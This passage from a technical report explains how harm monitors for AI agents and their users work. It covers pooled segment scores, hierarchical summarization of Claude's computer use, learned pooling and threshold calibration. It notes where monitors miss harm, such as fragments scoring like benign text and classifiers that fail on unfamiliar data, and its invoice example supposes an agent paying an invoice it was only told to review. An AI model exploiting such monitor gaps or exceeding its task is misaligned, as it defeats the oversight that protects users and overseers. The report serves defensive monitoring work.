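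With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, the system detected 65.8% of the attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of benign conversations. The ordinary monitor detected 55% at the same false-alarm rate, though the system's advantage narrowed as benign traffic grew. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the language model reads only the suspicious groups. The trigger depends on the individual scores being at least moderately high, so fragments that score exactly like benign text could escape the second reading.

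### Summaries judged together

Some harm becomes visible only over hundreds of interactions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a suspicion score for one click cannot distinguish the two.

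The method, which Anthropic introduced to monitor Claude's use of computers, works in two stages. A language model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened. A second prompt then gives the model hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and asks for a report on the overall pattern, a harm rating and references to representative interactions. Human reviewers read the report and check the interactions it cites. Because the summaries are in words, the model can also flag harms that nobody listed in advance, as it did with attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

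Human raters judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. Errors matter more when harm depends on a combination of interactions. If ten interactions are all needed to recognise a pattern, and each summary independently has a 98% chance of including what matters, all ten summaries will include it only 82% of the time. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on overall usage highly reliable in practice but published no detection rate for them. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested the approach separately and found that it improved monitoring, and that the newer of two Claude models gained more.

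The method needs a language model to read all the traffic once and people to review the reports it flags. It also works best after the fact, because a pattern of use takes time to form.

### Learning how segments count

A developer can also train a model to do the pooling. In multiple-instance learning, a model trains on examples that have many parts, but only the whole example has a label. Here, each transcript is labeled as harmful or not, and the model has to learn how the segments contribute to that label. The attention probes described earlier use this approach. It suits the available data because, according to *StepSafe* (2026), existing agent-safety datasets give only one safe-or-unsafe label per trajectory.

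The traditional version of the method assumes that a transcript is harmful if at least one of its segments is, so it takes the maximum segment score as the transcript's score. This assumption fails when segments are harmful only in combination. Fujikawa and Sato's hallucination detector is more flexible because it pools each feature separately before computing a score.

In the invoice example, let one feature be 1 for a request to review an invoice and another be 1 for a payment. The sum of each feature's maximum over the transcript is 2 when the agent pays an invoice it should only have reviewed and 1 when the user asked for the payment, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the two cases. But if a user asks the agent to review one invoice and pay another, the sum is also 2, which raises a false alarm. Taking the maximum discards the order of the segments and which request led to which payment.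 A recurrent network, or a transformer that processes the transcript in order, can learn these relationships, which is the strongest reason to learn the pooling rule.

Fujikawa and Sato's learned-pooling detector added a median of only 0.5% to response time. Learned pooling can also be accurate on familiar data. Jiao and Anderson used transcript labels from six datasets to train classifiers on the internal states of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model that they left unchanged. Their best version had an F1 score, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, of 86.2%, compared with 62.3% for the best open guard model.

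That lead nearly disappeared on unfamiliar data. When they left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the classifier on it, its average score fell to 65.7%, against 61.1% for the guard. On the dataset that supplied the pairs with different tool descriptions, its score dropped from 86.5% to 48.3%. The classifier had evidently learned much that was specific to each dataset.

Long transcripts make this worse, because they contain more accidental patterns to learn and harmful examples are scarce. Fujikawa and Sato derived an upper bound on how well their network can fit random labels, a standard measure of the risk of overfitting. The bound grows with √(T/n), where T is the length of the longest example and n is the number of labelled examples. If transcripts become 100 times longer, keeping the bound constant would need 100 times as many labelled examples. An upper bound does not prove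 that so many are necessary, but training only on short examples can fail, as it did for the attention probe in the Gemini study.

A learned rule's detection rate is also hard to predict. For the mean or the maximum, a developer can calculate how many segments would have to shift, and by how much, to raise an alarm. No comparable formula exists for a neural network, so the developer has to test it on examples of each kind of harm.

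### A threshold for a learned score

False alarms are easier to control, because a learned rule still produces one score per transcript. The developer can set the threshold with the order-statistic rule, as with any other pooled score, using benign transcripts held out from training. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's complexity, but retraining changes the scores, so the developer then has to set the threshold again.

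Calibration can still fail if too many benign transcripts share the highest possible score. Pramod and colleagues tested six main combinations of monitor and threat with Gemma 4. In five of them, every threshold that raised any alarms had a false-alarm rate above 2%. A developer who needs a 1% rate would have to use finer-grained scores or improve the monitor.

The detection rate is harder to establish, because measuring it requires harmful transcripts. If a learned monitor catches 40 of 50 harmful transcripts that the developer held back from training, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 66% to 90%. That interval applies only to harm that resembles the harm in those 50 transcripts.
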